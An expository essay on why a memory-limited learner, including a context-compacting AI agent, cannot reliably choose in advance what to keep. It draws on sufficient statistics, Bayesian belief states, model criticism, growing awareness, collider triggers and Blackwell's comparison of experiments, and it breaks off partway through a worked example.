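# Deciding in advance what information to store: why a fixed criterion cannot anticipate later relevance

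## Deciding what to keep before knowing what will matter

A learner that cannot store everything it observes must discard some of it, usually before it knows what the information will be for. This applies to people, organisations, scientific instruments and computer programs. Bhattacharjee and Mahajan (2022) study a simple version of this problem in *Learning what to remember*. A learner receives an endless stream of facts, can store only a fixed number of them, and is occasionally asked about one. It makes a mistake each time it is asked about a fact it has not stored. They note that the right policy "might not be clear at the outset". A stronger claim is that no learner can choose reliably by a criterion of importance fixed in advance as its experience grows.

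The problem has recently become a practical one for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a language model repeatedly. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's working record outgrows the window, the agent has to shorten it, which developers call compaction. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Compaction Theory* that the agent commits to the shortened record before the next query arrives, so what it keeps cannot depend on that query.

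### The minutes of a meeting

A note-taker writes one page of minutes for a two-hour meeting about a new pump: the decisions, who is responsible for what, and the deadlines. During the meeting, an engineer remarks that one of the test units felt hot. Nobody takes it up, and the note-taker leaves it out. A month later, pumps start to fail, and a manager asks whether anyone had noticed overheating before the launch. The engineer's remark isn't in the minutes, although everyone who wanted to know what the meeting decided has found the answer there.

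The *history* is everything the learner has observed so far, here the full two hours. The *retained state* is what the learner still holds of its history, in any form it can consult later. It would include a sound recording, if one existed. The *criterion* is the rule or objective that scores what is worth keeping, such as "decisions, names and deadlines", and the learner sets it before knowing the later questions. *Learning What to Remember* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) proposes a more elaborate criterion for AI agents, a weighted sum of seven factors that include emotional intensity, goal relevance and reliability. A *later question* is any future demand on memory, which could be a query like the manager's, a task, a decision or a test of a new hypothesis.

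Deletion differs from other mistakes because it removes the material that a correction would need. A note-taker who adds up the sales figures wrongly can redo the sum if the figures are in the notes. But suppose two meetings are identical except that the engineer mentions the heat in only one of them. If the notes leave out that remark, both meetings produce the same page. A reader who has only the page must give the manager the same answer in both cases, and in one of them that answer is wrong. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) state this formally for agents in *KVMEM*. If two histories H₁ and H₂ have the same summary, so that C(H₁) = C(H₂), then nobody can recover from the summary alone any detail on which they differ. *Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (2026) proves that when the two histories are equally likely and call for different answers, even a reader who answers at random is right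 at most half the time on average. The proof also covers histories that call for the same answer today but different answers after some further event, so a summary can pass every check on the day it is written and still lack what a later question needs.

Experiments with language models show the same problem. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave four models a task that could require any of eight earlier results, with room in memory for only four. When the needed result was missing, the models were right 11.3% of the time. Restoring it raised that to 100%, while adding an irrelevant value of equal length lowered it to 0%, so the models could do the step and lacked only the information. A better search of the memory doesn't help once the item is gone. In *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a small memory that kept the most recent facts always held the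 needed fact when at most two others had arrived since. It held the fact 58.5% of the time after three to five others and never after six to nine, even though the search had access to the question.

### The argument step by step

The case against a fixed criterion has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The retained state is smaller than the history, so some differences between possible histories disappear from it.
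2. A criterion fixed now ranks items by a present picture of their future use.
3. Experience goes on to change the learner's tasks, surroundings and hypotheses in ways that this picture omits.
4. Therefore some of what the learner discards will turn out to matter, and no criterion fixed at the start can reliably prevent it.

Storage is cheap, and agents often keep a full transcript on disk, as Tirmazi and colleagues note. This seems to count against premise 1, but the tight limit is on how much the model can read. They calculate the cost of summarizing a history of 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) afresh for each query. With Claude Fable 5, a large commercial model, each 100,000-token summary costs about $13 and takes about 26 minutes to generate. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*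 that an agent that is part of its world always has less capacity than that world. This argument from principle supports the premise only indirectly, because a learner's history is a small part of its world, and a short enough history may fit within the learner's capacity.

Losing information also matters only if the information is needed later. If the only later question is the total of a column of numbers, a learner can keep the running sum and drop the numbers without losing anything it will need. The other two premises are needed to show that the loss does harm.

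Premise 2 rests on a general fact about learning, which is that a learner cannot make predictions from data alone. The sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number doubles the one before, and with 14 if the gaps grow by two. Both rules fit the data, so a learner that predicts 16 must prefer doubling for some reason that the data do not contain. The assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some conclusions over others that fit the same data are called its *inductive bias*. A criterion for what to remember includes similar assumptions about what will be useful later. Bhattacharjee and Mahajan describe policies that give every fact a fixed score and always keep the highest-scoring facts seen so far. One policy might give higher scores to facts about geography and another to facts about finance. Two learners using these policies can accept all the same facts as true and still store ones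 that answer different questions.

In *EMBER*, Li, Banerjee and Che (2026) trained a language model to pick excerpts from long conversation histories before it saw the question, with room for 8,192 tokens. It kept about 32% of the evidence later needed to answer the questions, while the best of the simpler methods kept about 27%. When the researchers filled the same space with excerpts already marked as the needed evidence, practically all of it fitted. The space was therefore large enough, and the model missed evidence because it didn't know the question. The result shows how far one good method falls short, and a better one may close part of the gap.

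Premise 3 is easy to overstate, because a fixed criterion can still rank items differently as the learner's situation changes. *StateComp* (2026) gives the example of an error report that determines a programmer's next step and becomes replaceable once the programmer has found the cause and noted it. A constraint from the start of the same job may stay necessary to the end. An item's value therefore depends partly on the learner's situation, but a rule written in advance can allow for that, for example by keeping error reports until someone has explained them. The argument depends on changes that the rule does not provide for and that make an item more valuable after the learner has discarded it, as happened with the remark about the hot test unit.

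Such changes are normal in *continual learning*, which means learning from a stream of changing data or tasks without starting afresh. Much of machine learning instead trains a system once, on a fixed collection of data. In the setting that Lewandowski and colleagues construct, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But new training can overwrite a neural network's old abilities, because the network holds most of what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This loss is known as catastrophic forgetting. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (2020) proves that the best possible continual learner generally needs perfect memory of its past. Rice Business, reporting research by Liu and co-authors, says that for learners under real constraints, "selective forgetting is often what keeps learning possible." The two claims are compatible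 because the theorem describes an ideal learner, while the advice is for learners that can't maintain perfect memory.

### Known odds, wrong odds and unforeseen questions

The argument lumps together three situations that differ in what the learner knows about later questions, and its force is different in each.

With *known odds*, the learner has correct probabilities for the later questions. Suppose the note-taker has room for one topic and knows that 70% of queries will concern the budget, 20% the deadlines and 10% the test results. Minutes about the budget will fail to answer 30% of queries, and any other choice will fail more often. The loss comes entirely from premise 1, the small memory, so reducing it would take a longer page rather than a cleverer criterion.

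When the odds are known, forgetting sometimes loses nothing useful. In *Update Then Forget*, royf (2013) supposes that a poker player gains about 50 bits of information about the deck during a hand, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The shuffle then makes all of it useless except the two or three bits that revealed something about the opponent. From this, royf concludes that an ideal agent should update its beliefs on new evidence and then forget the evidence. Statisticians call a summary that permits this a sufficient statistic. Such a summary depends on a correct model, as a commenter hinted by asking about a player whose model of the deck is wrong.

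With *wrong odds*, the learner can list the later questions but assigns them incorrect probabilities. Suppose the note-taker keeps the page on the budget, as before, but 70% of the questions concern the test results and only 10% concern the budget. The same page now fails on 90% of the questions, while a page of equal length on the test results would have failed on 30%. This case depends mainly on premise 2, because the ranking inherits the error in the probabilities it is based on.

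Mehrotra and colleagues tested a case of this with an agent that stored sixteen labelled values, could keep four at hand, and then received 48 queries, most of them about a few of the labels. A fixed rule had the right value at hand for 11.1% of the queries, while a rule that dropped the least-used value had it for 49.3%. When the queries were spread evenly across the labels, tracking use gave no advantage. The agent could still fetch a missing value from outside, so a miss required a lookup but hardly ever caused an error. A note-taker who has thrown away the other topics can't recover them, and can use the manager's question only to decide what to keep at the next meeting.

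An *unforeseen question* is one that the learner cannot yet express. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* distinguishes such cases from roulette, where the odds are easy to calculate, and from ordinary decisions, where they are hard to know. Early industrialists, for example, could not assign a probability to a global greenhouse effect because they had not thought of the possibility.

Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, face 40 million collisions a second and can save roughly 1,000 of them, according to Fermilab's *AXOL1TL*. A filter called the trigger immediately chooses which to keep. Conventional triggers look for predefined signatures, and Ding (2025) warns in *RL-Driven Anomaly Detection for Adaptive Trigger Menus at the LHC* that new physics that doesn't match these signatures may go unrecorded. Pearkes (2025) notes in *Anomaly Triggers for Exotics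 Searches* that any interesting events the trigger misses are lost permanently.

Physicists at CMS, one of the collider's large experiments, have responded by adding algorithms that look for unusual collisions without any predefined signal. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that two of these algorithms selected more than four billion events in 2024. This broadens the range of collisions that can be kept, but the algorithms still apply a criterion. They learn what is standard from a random sample of collisions, as CERN's *Smarter decisions at the speed of collisions* explains, and a new phenomenon that closely resembles the standard ones would still be lost.

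In such cases, the argument depends mainly on premise 3. Better statistics on past questions do not help with a question that nobody has been able to ask. A learner may well suspect that its picture of the world is incomplete, and *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models such an agent. She can estimate how likely she is to observe something inexplicable and how valuable that might be, but she cannot predict which observation would make her abandon her current view of the world. Her suspicion is a reason to reserve some memory for the unexpected, but it does not help her choose what to store there.

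### Two opposing views

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, hold that a general criterion such as prediction or compression is enough for deciding what to keep, because "nonpredictive information is useless to the organism" whatever its tasks. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, would avoid the choice by storing everything: "If you can store the data, do not throw it away!"

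## What a summary built for one hypothesis throws away

Statisticians can state exactly when a learner can discard data without losing anything, and their account supports the case for a fixed criterion. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to estimate *w*, its chance of landing heads. If the tosses are independent and *w* stays the same, every sequence with five heads has probability *w*⁵(1 − *w*)⁵. The 252 such sequences are equally likely whatever the value of *w*, so once the learner knows the number of heads, their order adds no information about *w*. The count is a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about a stated unknown, given a stated model. Here the unknown is *w*, and the model is that the tosses are independent and *w* is constant.

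In *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory*, Skyrms describes a learner that keeps a diary of its evidence and shortens the entries in this way. It replaces a record of any length with two numbers, the number of tosses and the number of heads. If the learner's starting beliefs about *w* follow a beta distribution, a family of curves with two parameters *a* and *b*, it can learn by addition, so that *y* heads in *x* tosses change the parameters to *a* + *y* and *b* + *x* − *y*. A learner that starts from *a* = *b* = 1, which treats every bias as equally likely, arrives at *a* = *b* = 6 after five heads in ten tosses.

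Not every model allows this. Skyrms notes that, under certain regularity conditions, a sufficient statistic of fixed size exists only for distributions in the exponential families, which include the normal and the Poisson. For other models, the summary may have to grow with the data, even when the model is correct and the learner knows exactly what it must estimate.

### The belief state

Many learners have to track something that changes, unlike a coin's fixed bias. In *The Bayesian Agent* (2012), royf applies the idea of sufficiency to them. The learner's memory must keep all the information in the history about the present state of the world. Because the older observations are gone, the learner must also be able to compute the new memory from only the previous memory and the newest observation. The learner's current probabilities over the possible states of the world, its *belief state*,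 meet both requirements. They are also a minimal sufficient statistic, so the learner can't compress them further without losing information about the present.

Each update has two steps:

- Prediction: the probability of each new state *w*′ is the sum, over all old states *w*, of belief(*w*) × *p*(*w*′ | *w*).
- Correction: the new belief in *w*′ is proportional to *σ*(*o* | *w*′) times that predicted probability.

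Here *p* is the chance that the world moves from one state to another, and *σ* is the chance of observing *o* in a given state. If the learner acts, *p* also depends on the action.

Suppose a pump is either sound or worn. A sound pump has a 10% chance of becoming worn each day, and a worn one stays worn. A sensor reports heat on 80% of days if the pump is worn and on 20% if it is sound. A learner that starts with a 50% belief in "worn" predicts 55% for the next day. The sensor then reports heat. Multiplying each probability by the chance of a heat report gives 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 for worn and 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 for sound, so the new belief in "worn" is 0.44/0.53, or 83%. The following day's update starts from 83%, and the learner no longer needs the sensor reading.

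This is the reasoning behind royf's advice to update on evidence and then forget it. In such a model the past affects the future only through the present, so a learner with all the available information about the present gains nothing from its history. The learner can also use the belief state to answer any later question about the pump's present or future condition, without knowing the question in advance. A theorem by John Wentworth singles out the same summary for a learner whose later tasks vary enough. A criterion fixed in advance can therefore work for unknown questions, as long as they all concern the state that the model describes.

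But both steps use *p* and *σ*, which the learner needs before it begins. One commenter on *The Bayesian Agent* objected that the agent, as described, knows only its observations. royf agreed and said that the designer supplies the rest. For example, the designers of a Mars rover know the gravity on Mars and can build it in, while leaving the wind at the landing site for the rover to measure. They could treat all of physics as unknown too, but royf concedes that so many possibilities would make learning harder.

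Another commenter used jellybeans to show how predictions from the same draws depend on the model. Suppose three beans drawn from a bowl are all red. If the bowl began with ten red beans and ten white, the chance that the next is red is 7/17. If a monkey filled the bowl, picking red or white with even odds each time, the chance is 1/2. If the odds of red were themselves unknown, it is 4/5. In the monkey's case, the draws carry no information about the remaining beans, so a learner's beliefs about those beans don't change. If the learner forgets the draws and later finds out that the odds were unknown, it can't move to 4/5, because nothing it kept shows that the three beans were red.

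The commenter on *Update Then Forget* who asked about a wrong model of the deck raised this difficulty. royf answered that the advice is for a "perfect" agent, and that people are right not to follow it because "we update poorly and need the original data to compensate." This attributes the problem to poor updating, but the learner with the jellybeans updated correctly using a wrong model. A perfect agent would therefore also have to start with the true model among its possibilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, point out that a Bayesian agent can't include every possible truth from the start, "not in practice, and not even in theory".

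### A coin that repeats itself

The records HHHHHTTTTT and HTHTHTHTHT each contain five heads in ten tosses, so a learner that assumes independent tosses reaches the same belief about the coin's bias from either one. Someone then suggests that the coin is "sticky", meaning that the first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails and every later toss repeats the previous result with probability 0.9.

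A fair coin with independent tosses produces any given record of ten tosses with probability 1/1,024. The first record contains eight repeats and one change, so the sticky coin produces it with probability 0.5 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1, or about 0.0215, which is 22 times the fair coin's probability. The second record contains nine changes, so the sticky coin produces it with probability 0.5 × 0.1⁹, about one two-millionth of the fair coin's probability.

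A learner that kept only the count can still calculate how often each coin gives five heads in ten flips. The fair coin does so 24.6% of the time, and the sticky coin does so about 7.2% of the time because its long streaks tend to make the totals lopsided.

| Retained state | After HHHHHTTTTT | After HTHTHTHTHT |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 22 to 1 for the sticky coin | about 2 million to 1 for the fair coin |
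| Count only | 3.4 to 1 for the fair coin | 3.4 to 1 for the fair coin |

If the learner saw the first record, the count now leads it away from the hypothesis that the lost data supported, even though the learner's arithmetic is correct at every stage.

These ratios measure only the evidence from the tosses, so the learner still has to multiply them by its prior odds for the two coins. A learner who thinks of the sticky coin only after noticing the streaks should probably give it low prior odds. But a learner without the record can't do the calculation.

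The learner could have stored the number of repeats along with the count. That would be enough to test for stickiness, but testing whether the coin copies the toss before last would require another number. Each of these numbers is easy to add if the learner already has the hypothesis in mind.

### Checking the model

The order of the tosses is also useful to a learner that has never thought of a sticky coin. If the tosses are independent, the 252 arrangements of five heads and five tails are equally likely, whatever the bias. Only two of them consist of two unbroken streaks and only two alternate throughout, so these extremes together have a probability of 4 in 252, or 1.6%, and either record gives some reason to doubt independence. Mayo (2018), in *Tour IV More Auditing*, quotes the statistician David Cox on the principle behind such tests, which is that the information in the data splits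 into one part for estimating the unknowns and another for criticising the model. Here the count is used to estimate the bias, and the order, once the count is known, is used to criticise the model. A learner that keeps only a sufficient statistic, in this case the count, has deleted the order.

Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, draws the same line between estimation and criticism. Residuals are the differences between the data and the model's predictions. In the standard linear model, he observes, they contain no information if the model is true, yet statisticians examine them to find out whether it is false. The posterior distribution, the learner's belief after seeing the data, "can supply no information about the adequacy of the model".

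Box gives an example of three models whose probabilities, given the data, are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. Suppose a fourth model, which nobody has thought of, is a thousand times more probable than those three together. Including it lowers the third model's probability from 0.998 to about 0.001. Nobody could have foreseen this from the original three probabilities. Box thinks it highly likely that the third model's residuals would have shown that it was unacceptable and provided clues to the fourth, but a learner that stored the 0.998 and deleted the data can't compute those residuals.

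Mayo recounts a pest-control case where this kind of detail mattered. Jerzy Neyman, a founder of modern statistics, first modeled the number of moth larvae on each plot of a field with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that each larva's location is independent of the others. The counts fit the model poorly. Beall, an expert on the larvae, explained that a moth lays its eggs in batches and that the larvae crawl slowly, so a plot with one larva probably has more from the same batch. Neyman then devised a new, "contagious" distribution. Under the Poisson model, the total number of larvae is a sufficient statistic for their average density. Someone who trusted that model and kept only the total would have had a good estimate of the density but no sign of the clustering.

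A learner can check its model before deleting the data, and sometimes even a short summary is enough for the check. In another of Box's examples, a model predicts about two successes in ten trials, but eight occur. The probability of a result at least that surprising is 0.0013, so the count alone discredits the model. But the count can't show whether successive trials depend on each other. A learner that runs a fixed set of checks and then deletes its data will catch the failures those checks can detect but lose the evidence of others. Choosing the checks is therefore another decision about what matters, made before the learner knows which hypothesis will replace its model.

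### Hypotheses that arrive late

When a replacement hypothesis does turn up, standard Bayesian learning has no way to add it. The learner divides its probability among a fixed list of hypotheses, and new data only shift probability within that list. A hypothesis outside the list has probability zero, which no evidence can raise. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five test strips come out positive. The chance of this is 1 in 10 billion for the careful kitchen and 1 in 3,125 for the careless one, so an inspector who began with even odds now thinks carelessness more than three million times as likely. But five positives would be very surprising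 even in a careless kitchen. She then considers that the strips themselves may be contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she gives the three hypotheses equal prior probabilities, the old results make contamination 3,125 times as likely as carelessness.

To allow for this, Wenmackers and Romeijn propose an "open-minded" Bayesian who sets aside an unspecified amount of probability for a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "none of those listed". A new hypothesis takes its share from the catch-all, and the learner calculates its present probability as if it had been on the list from the start. To do this, the learner needs the probability of the old evidence under the new hypothesis, and so must still have that evidence or a summary that happens to be sufficient for the new hypothesis too.

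The form of the record also matters. If the inspector wrote down "five infected dishes" instead of "five positive strips", her notes would contain the assumption she now doubts. Wenmackers and Romeijn remark in a footnote that "raw data should be sacrosanct". Skyrms describes a similar problem for a learner that accepts a false statement as certain. The learner sets the probability of the statement's negation to zero and loses the relative probabilities of the cases it has ruled out, so it can't simply reverse the step when it discovers the mistake. If it keeps a diary of its original probabilities and all the evidence, it can strike out the false entry and recalculate.

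Wenmackers and Romeijn also describe a "silent" version that requires much less memory. The learner gives the new hypothesis whatever present probability *p* seems right and multiplies the probabilities of the old hypotheses by 1 − *p*. It needs to remember only its current probabilities. They acknowledge that the old evidence may then have no influence on *p*. Under this rule, the inspector could assign contamination a probability of either 1% or 99%.

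Using old evidence is also risky, because someone who has seen the data can invent a hypothesis that fits them perfectly. Sterkenburg and de Heide calculate that after ten typical tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a hypothesis made to match the record needs a prior probability of only about 1/200 to reach a posterior probability above 1/10. They prove that an endless supply of such hypotheses can stop an open-minded Bayesian from ever settling on the right predictions, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis. Their "forward-looking" remedy limits the prior probabilities of new hypotheses and treats each one as having predicted the past exactly as well as the learner did. A new hypothesis then gains or loses probability only through its predictions of later data.

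Their result weakens the case for keeping old data. A learner that goes on seeing data of the same kind can test a late hypothesis on new data. If the coin is sticky and still at hand, there is a more than three in four chance that ten new tosses will favour stickiness by at least 22 to 1. The inspector can open another packet of strips. But some evidence doesn't recur, such as how one test unit behaved on a particular afternoon before the launch of a pump, and the forward-looking learner will then get no new data to test the hypothesis on.

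A wider literature covers how beliefs should change when a learner becomes aware of a possibility it never considered. Pettigrew says in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that epistemologists have a well-developed account of learning from evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to growing awareness. A prominent proposal is "reverse Bayesianism", which the economists Karni and Vierø introduced in 2013. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the rule as P₁(E)/P₁(F) = P₀(E)/P₀(F), where P₀ and P₁ are the learner's probabilities before and after its awareness grows, and E and F are any two events it already knew about.

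This rule, too, needs only the learner's latest probabilities. Suppose a learner has counted five heads in ten tosses and is comparing a fair coin with one that lands heads 70% of the time. The count favours the fair coin by 2.4 to 1. When the learner hears of the sticky coin, the rule requires it to keep that ratio but doesn't settle how much probability the sticky coin should receive. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, make the general point that the rule does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they add an assumption to narrow them down. The full record of tosses would have helped the learner set the sticky coin's probability.

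Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality does not in general require a learner to preserve its old ratios. The inspector's case suggests why. Before she thought of contaminated strips, she considered a careless kitchen over three million times as likely as a careful one. If the strips are contaminated, the tests gave no evidence about the kitchen, and the odds return almost to their starting value. (Wenmackers and Romeijn can keep the old ratio because their two original hypotheses both include working strips.) To make this correction, the inspector has to know that her confidence came from the strips, which she couldn't tell from the odds alone.

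Other proposals require the learner to have kept different things. Schipper (2025) describes an agent with several candidate priors and a degree of confidence in each. The agent may drop the prior it has been using when it becomes aware of something new, so it must have kept the alternatives. In Roussos (2024), *Awareness revision and belief extension*, the agent first revises its picture of what is possible and then extends its probabilities to the new picture, so it needs a record of both its old possibilities and its old probabilities. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to growing awareness because it treats the growth as a refinement. Even if she is right and the probabilities need no new rule, a learner that has come to distinguish sticky coins from independent ones still needs the order of the tosses to tell which kind it has.

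### Whether anyone can predict future knowledge

All these accounts leave open where new hypotheses come from. Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can foresee them. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no one can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so no one can predict the course of history. He based the second premise on the claim that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them. Part of the idea is that anyone who could state next year's discovery today, along with the grounds for accepting it, would already have made the discovery.

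If Popper is right, the learner can't list all its later hypotheses in advance and keep whatever each would need. This supports the third premise of the case against a fixed criterion, that experience will change the learner's hypotheses in ways its present picture omits. Popper's argument applies to unforeseen questions but has little bearing on others, such as the manager's question about overheating pumps, which required no discovery and could have occurred to anyone at the meeting.

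Even if a learner can't predict a future theory, as Popper argues, it may still be able to predict which data the theory will need. It can expect that many hypotheses about coins, including ones it can't describe, will depend on the order of the tosses, so it can keep the order without foreseeing any of those hypotheses. Popper's claim is also about a predictor's own future results, so it doesn't rule out help from someone who knows more. The designers of the Mars rover can anticipate what the rover will need to learn, as a teacher can with a pupil. A learner at the edge of what anyone knows has no such help and must guess which kinds of detail will be useful. It may guess well, but Popper's argument can't be used to estimate how often.

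### Collisions that nobody kept

Particle physicists are in this position when they write the rules for a collider's trigger. In the first stage of the trigger at CMS, custom electronics have about four microseconds to decide on each collision. They pass roughly 100,000 of the 40 million collisions per second to a later stage, which runs on computers and makes the final selection. A typical rule keeps collisions that produce very energetic electrons, muons or photons.

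The newer anomaly-detection algorithms at CMS measure how much each collision differs from the usual ones and favour those that differ most, which is closer to what Box called criticism.

But the algorithms evaluate one collision at a time, and some discoveries are visible only across many. A single toss of the sticky coin looks exactly like a toss of a fair one. Similarly, physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012 partly through a slight excess of collisions that produced two photons, though they could not tell any individual Higgs collision from the far more numerous collisions that produce photon pairs in other ways. They had recorded those collisions because theory predicted such a signal and they had set the trigger to keep energetic photon pairs. Both kinds of trigger could miss an unpredicted particle that appeared only as a slight excess among ordinary-looking collisions.

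A random sample favors no particular signal, but it catches very little. If CMS randomly chose the thousand or so collisions it stores each second, it would keep one in 40,000, and it would record a process that occurs once a minute about once every four weeks. Collisions of the same kind recur, so when a theorist proposes a new signal, physicists can add a rule for it and collect new data while the collider runs. But from earlier years, they can search only the small fraction of collisions that some other rule happened to save.

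## Comparing two memories before the question is known

Physicists who set a trigger don't know which theory the data will be used to test, but they still have to choose between filters. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision that someone might base on it. His comparison doesn't require a list of the later questions or their probabilities, so it suits a learner with no information about what people will ask.

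Blackwell describes a source of information, which he calls an experiment, by the probability of each observation in each possible state of the world. A learner's memory fits this description because the state of the world affects the history, which determines what the learner keeps.

### Better for every decision

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, counts one source as more informative than another if its user can match whatever average losses the other source makes achievable, in every state of the world and for every set of available actions. He then relates this to a simpler idea, which economists now call a *garbling*. One source is a garbling of another if someone could produce it by adding noise to the other's output, without knowing the state of the world. In symbols, let σ(*s* | *θ*) be the chance that the first source gives signal *s* in state *θ*. The second source,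 σ′, is a garbling of the first if

σ′(*s*′ | *θ*) = Σₛ *K*(*s*′ | *s*) σ(*s* | *θ*),

where *K*, the chance of turning signal *s* into signal *s*′, is the same in every state.

The earlier pump sensor reports heat on 80% of days if the pump is worn and on 20% if it is sound. A clerk copies the readings but reverses one in four at random. The copy shows heat on 65% of days for a worn pump (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) and on 35% for a sound one. The original is at least as good as the copy for any purpose, because anyone who has it could reverse one in four readings at random and then do whatever a reader of the copy would do.

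The harder half of the theorem is the converse, that if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, adding noise to the first can produce the second. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for problems with two possible states. Sherman and Stein proved it for sources with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that did not require the outcomes to be finite in number.

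*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short geometrical proof. It describes a user's behaviour by the probability of each action in each state. The behaviours possible with a given source form a convex set, because the user can always mix two plans by tossing a coin. The proof then assumes that the second source is not a garbling of the first, and that each available action names one of the second source's signals. A user of the second source can repeat the signal, which produces a behaviour outside the first source's set. Some plane separates that behaviour from the set, and using its coefficients as payoffs gives a decision problem in which the user earns strictly more with the second source.

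Deleting information from memory never helps an ideal user, whatever the decision. A summary computed from the history is a garbling of it, and remains one whatever new hypotheses the learner later considers. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, write this as R\*(H) ≤ R\*(M) ≤ R\*(∅), where R\* is the lowest average loss, or risk, that a user can achieve with the full history (H), a memory of it (M), or nothing (∅). They assume the user can compute the memory from the history within its own limits. A language model whose context window is too small for the history doesn't meet this condition, so a good summary may well help it. Users who don't follow Bayes' rule can also lose from extra information. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) notes that for one family of non-Bayesian updating rules, there is always some decision in which a more informative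 source lowers the user's true average payoff.

The other consequence is that if neither of two summaries is a garbling of the other, each is better for some decision, so no ranking of the two can hold for every decision. Blackwell's order is therefore only partial, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and it leaves many pairs unranked.

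Suppose half of a factory's pumps are worn. A sound pump's peak temperature over a month is equally likely to be below 60°C or between 60°C and 90°C. A worn pump's peak is equally likely to be between 60°C and 90°C or above 90°C. The learner can store one bit per pump, recording either whether the peak passed 60°C or whether it passed 90°C. A peak below 60°C proves that the pump is sound, and a peak above 90°C proves that it is worn. Each bit can provide only one of these proofs, and adding noise to it cannot provide the other.

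The learner has to choose its bit before anyone knows what each mistake will cost. Later, a manager has to decide which pumps to replace. If leaving a worn pump in service costs 10 and replacing a sound one costs 1, she does better with the 60°C bit. She replaces every pump that passed 60°C. A quarter of all the pumps are sound but get replaced anyway, so the average loss is 0.25 per pump. With the 90°C bit, she can't tell which of the cooler pumps are safe to leave, so she replaces them all and loses 0.5 per pump. If the costs are reversed, the average loss is 0.25 with the 90°C bit and 0.5 with the 60°C bit.

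Two sources can also be garblings of each other, and they are then equally good for every decision. In Blackwell's theory, a sufficient statistic and the full data are related in this way. Someone who knows only the number of heads in ten independent tosses can write down a random sequence with that many heads, and it will have the same probabilities as a real record whatever the coin's bias. This no longer works once the list of states includes the sticky coin, whose tosses are not independent. The comparison therefore covers every decision about the states on the list, including decisions nobody has thought of, but not decisions about other states.

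### Information that costs nothing

The statistician I. J. Good reached a similar result about a single user in 1967. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, state it as the advice to look before you leap if looking is free. An agent that will learn which of several possibilities *p* is true can either choose an act *a* now or wait and choose after learning. The two options have these expected utilities:

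- Choosing now: the maximum over *a* of Σₚ P(*p*) × EU(*a* | *p*).
- Choosing after looking: Σₚ P(*p*) × (the maximum over *a* of EU(*a* | *p*)).

An agent that looks before acting can choose the best act for each possible observation, instead of taking one act for all of them. Each term in its expected utility is then at least as large as the corresponding term without looking, so looking can't lower expected utility. It can still lead to a worse outcome in a particular case, because a true observation can mislead.

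Good's theorem supports keeping any note that requires no resources to store or read, because the learner can consult it when a question arrives. The theorem doesn't help the learner choose which note to drop when the memory is full.

The theorem also has exceptions. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with sixty possible pointer positions, where a glance narrows the possibilities only to the true position and its two neighbours. A bet that the position is odd costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, and so does a bet that it is even. If the position is odd, two of the three candidates are even, so a person who looks becomes 67% confident in "even" and buys the losing bet. If the position is even, she buys the losing bet on "odd". She can foresee this, so she should refuse to look. Ahmed and Salow grant that this account of perception is disputed, but argue that the theorem is not a platitude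 if it depends on that dispute. They also argue that the theorem can fail for people who dislike variation in their payoffs more than standard decision theory allows, and note that it fails under some theories of imprecise probability. They cite earlier work that traces other failures to imperfect information processing, including forgetfulness and failures of imagination.

### Two projects and a joint release

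When neither memory is a garbling of the other, the learner needs something more to choose between them. Lin and colleagues show what is needed with an example in which an agent manages two projects and a release that depends on both. Fact *A* is true if the first project, Quince, is complete, and fact *B* is true if the second, Rue, has a valid audit receipt. Each is true with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and the joint release may go ahead only if both are true. The agent must later act on Quince, Rue and the release. A wrong action on either project adds a loss of 1/4, and a wrong decision on the release adds a loss of 1/2.

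With no memory, the agent is wrong about each project half the time, which adds 1/8 to the risk for each project. Its best policy is to hold the release, which is wrong in the one case in four where both facts are true and adds another 1/8. The total risk is 3/8.

If the agent keeps only *A*, it always handles Quince correctly, but its risk of error on the release is still one in four. When *A* is false, it rightly holds the release, but when *A* is true, the right decision still depends on the missing receipt.

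| Retained state | Loss on Quince | Loss on Rue | Loss on release | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| *A* only | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
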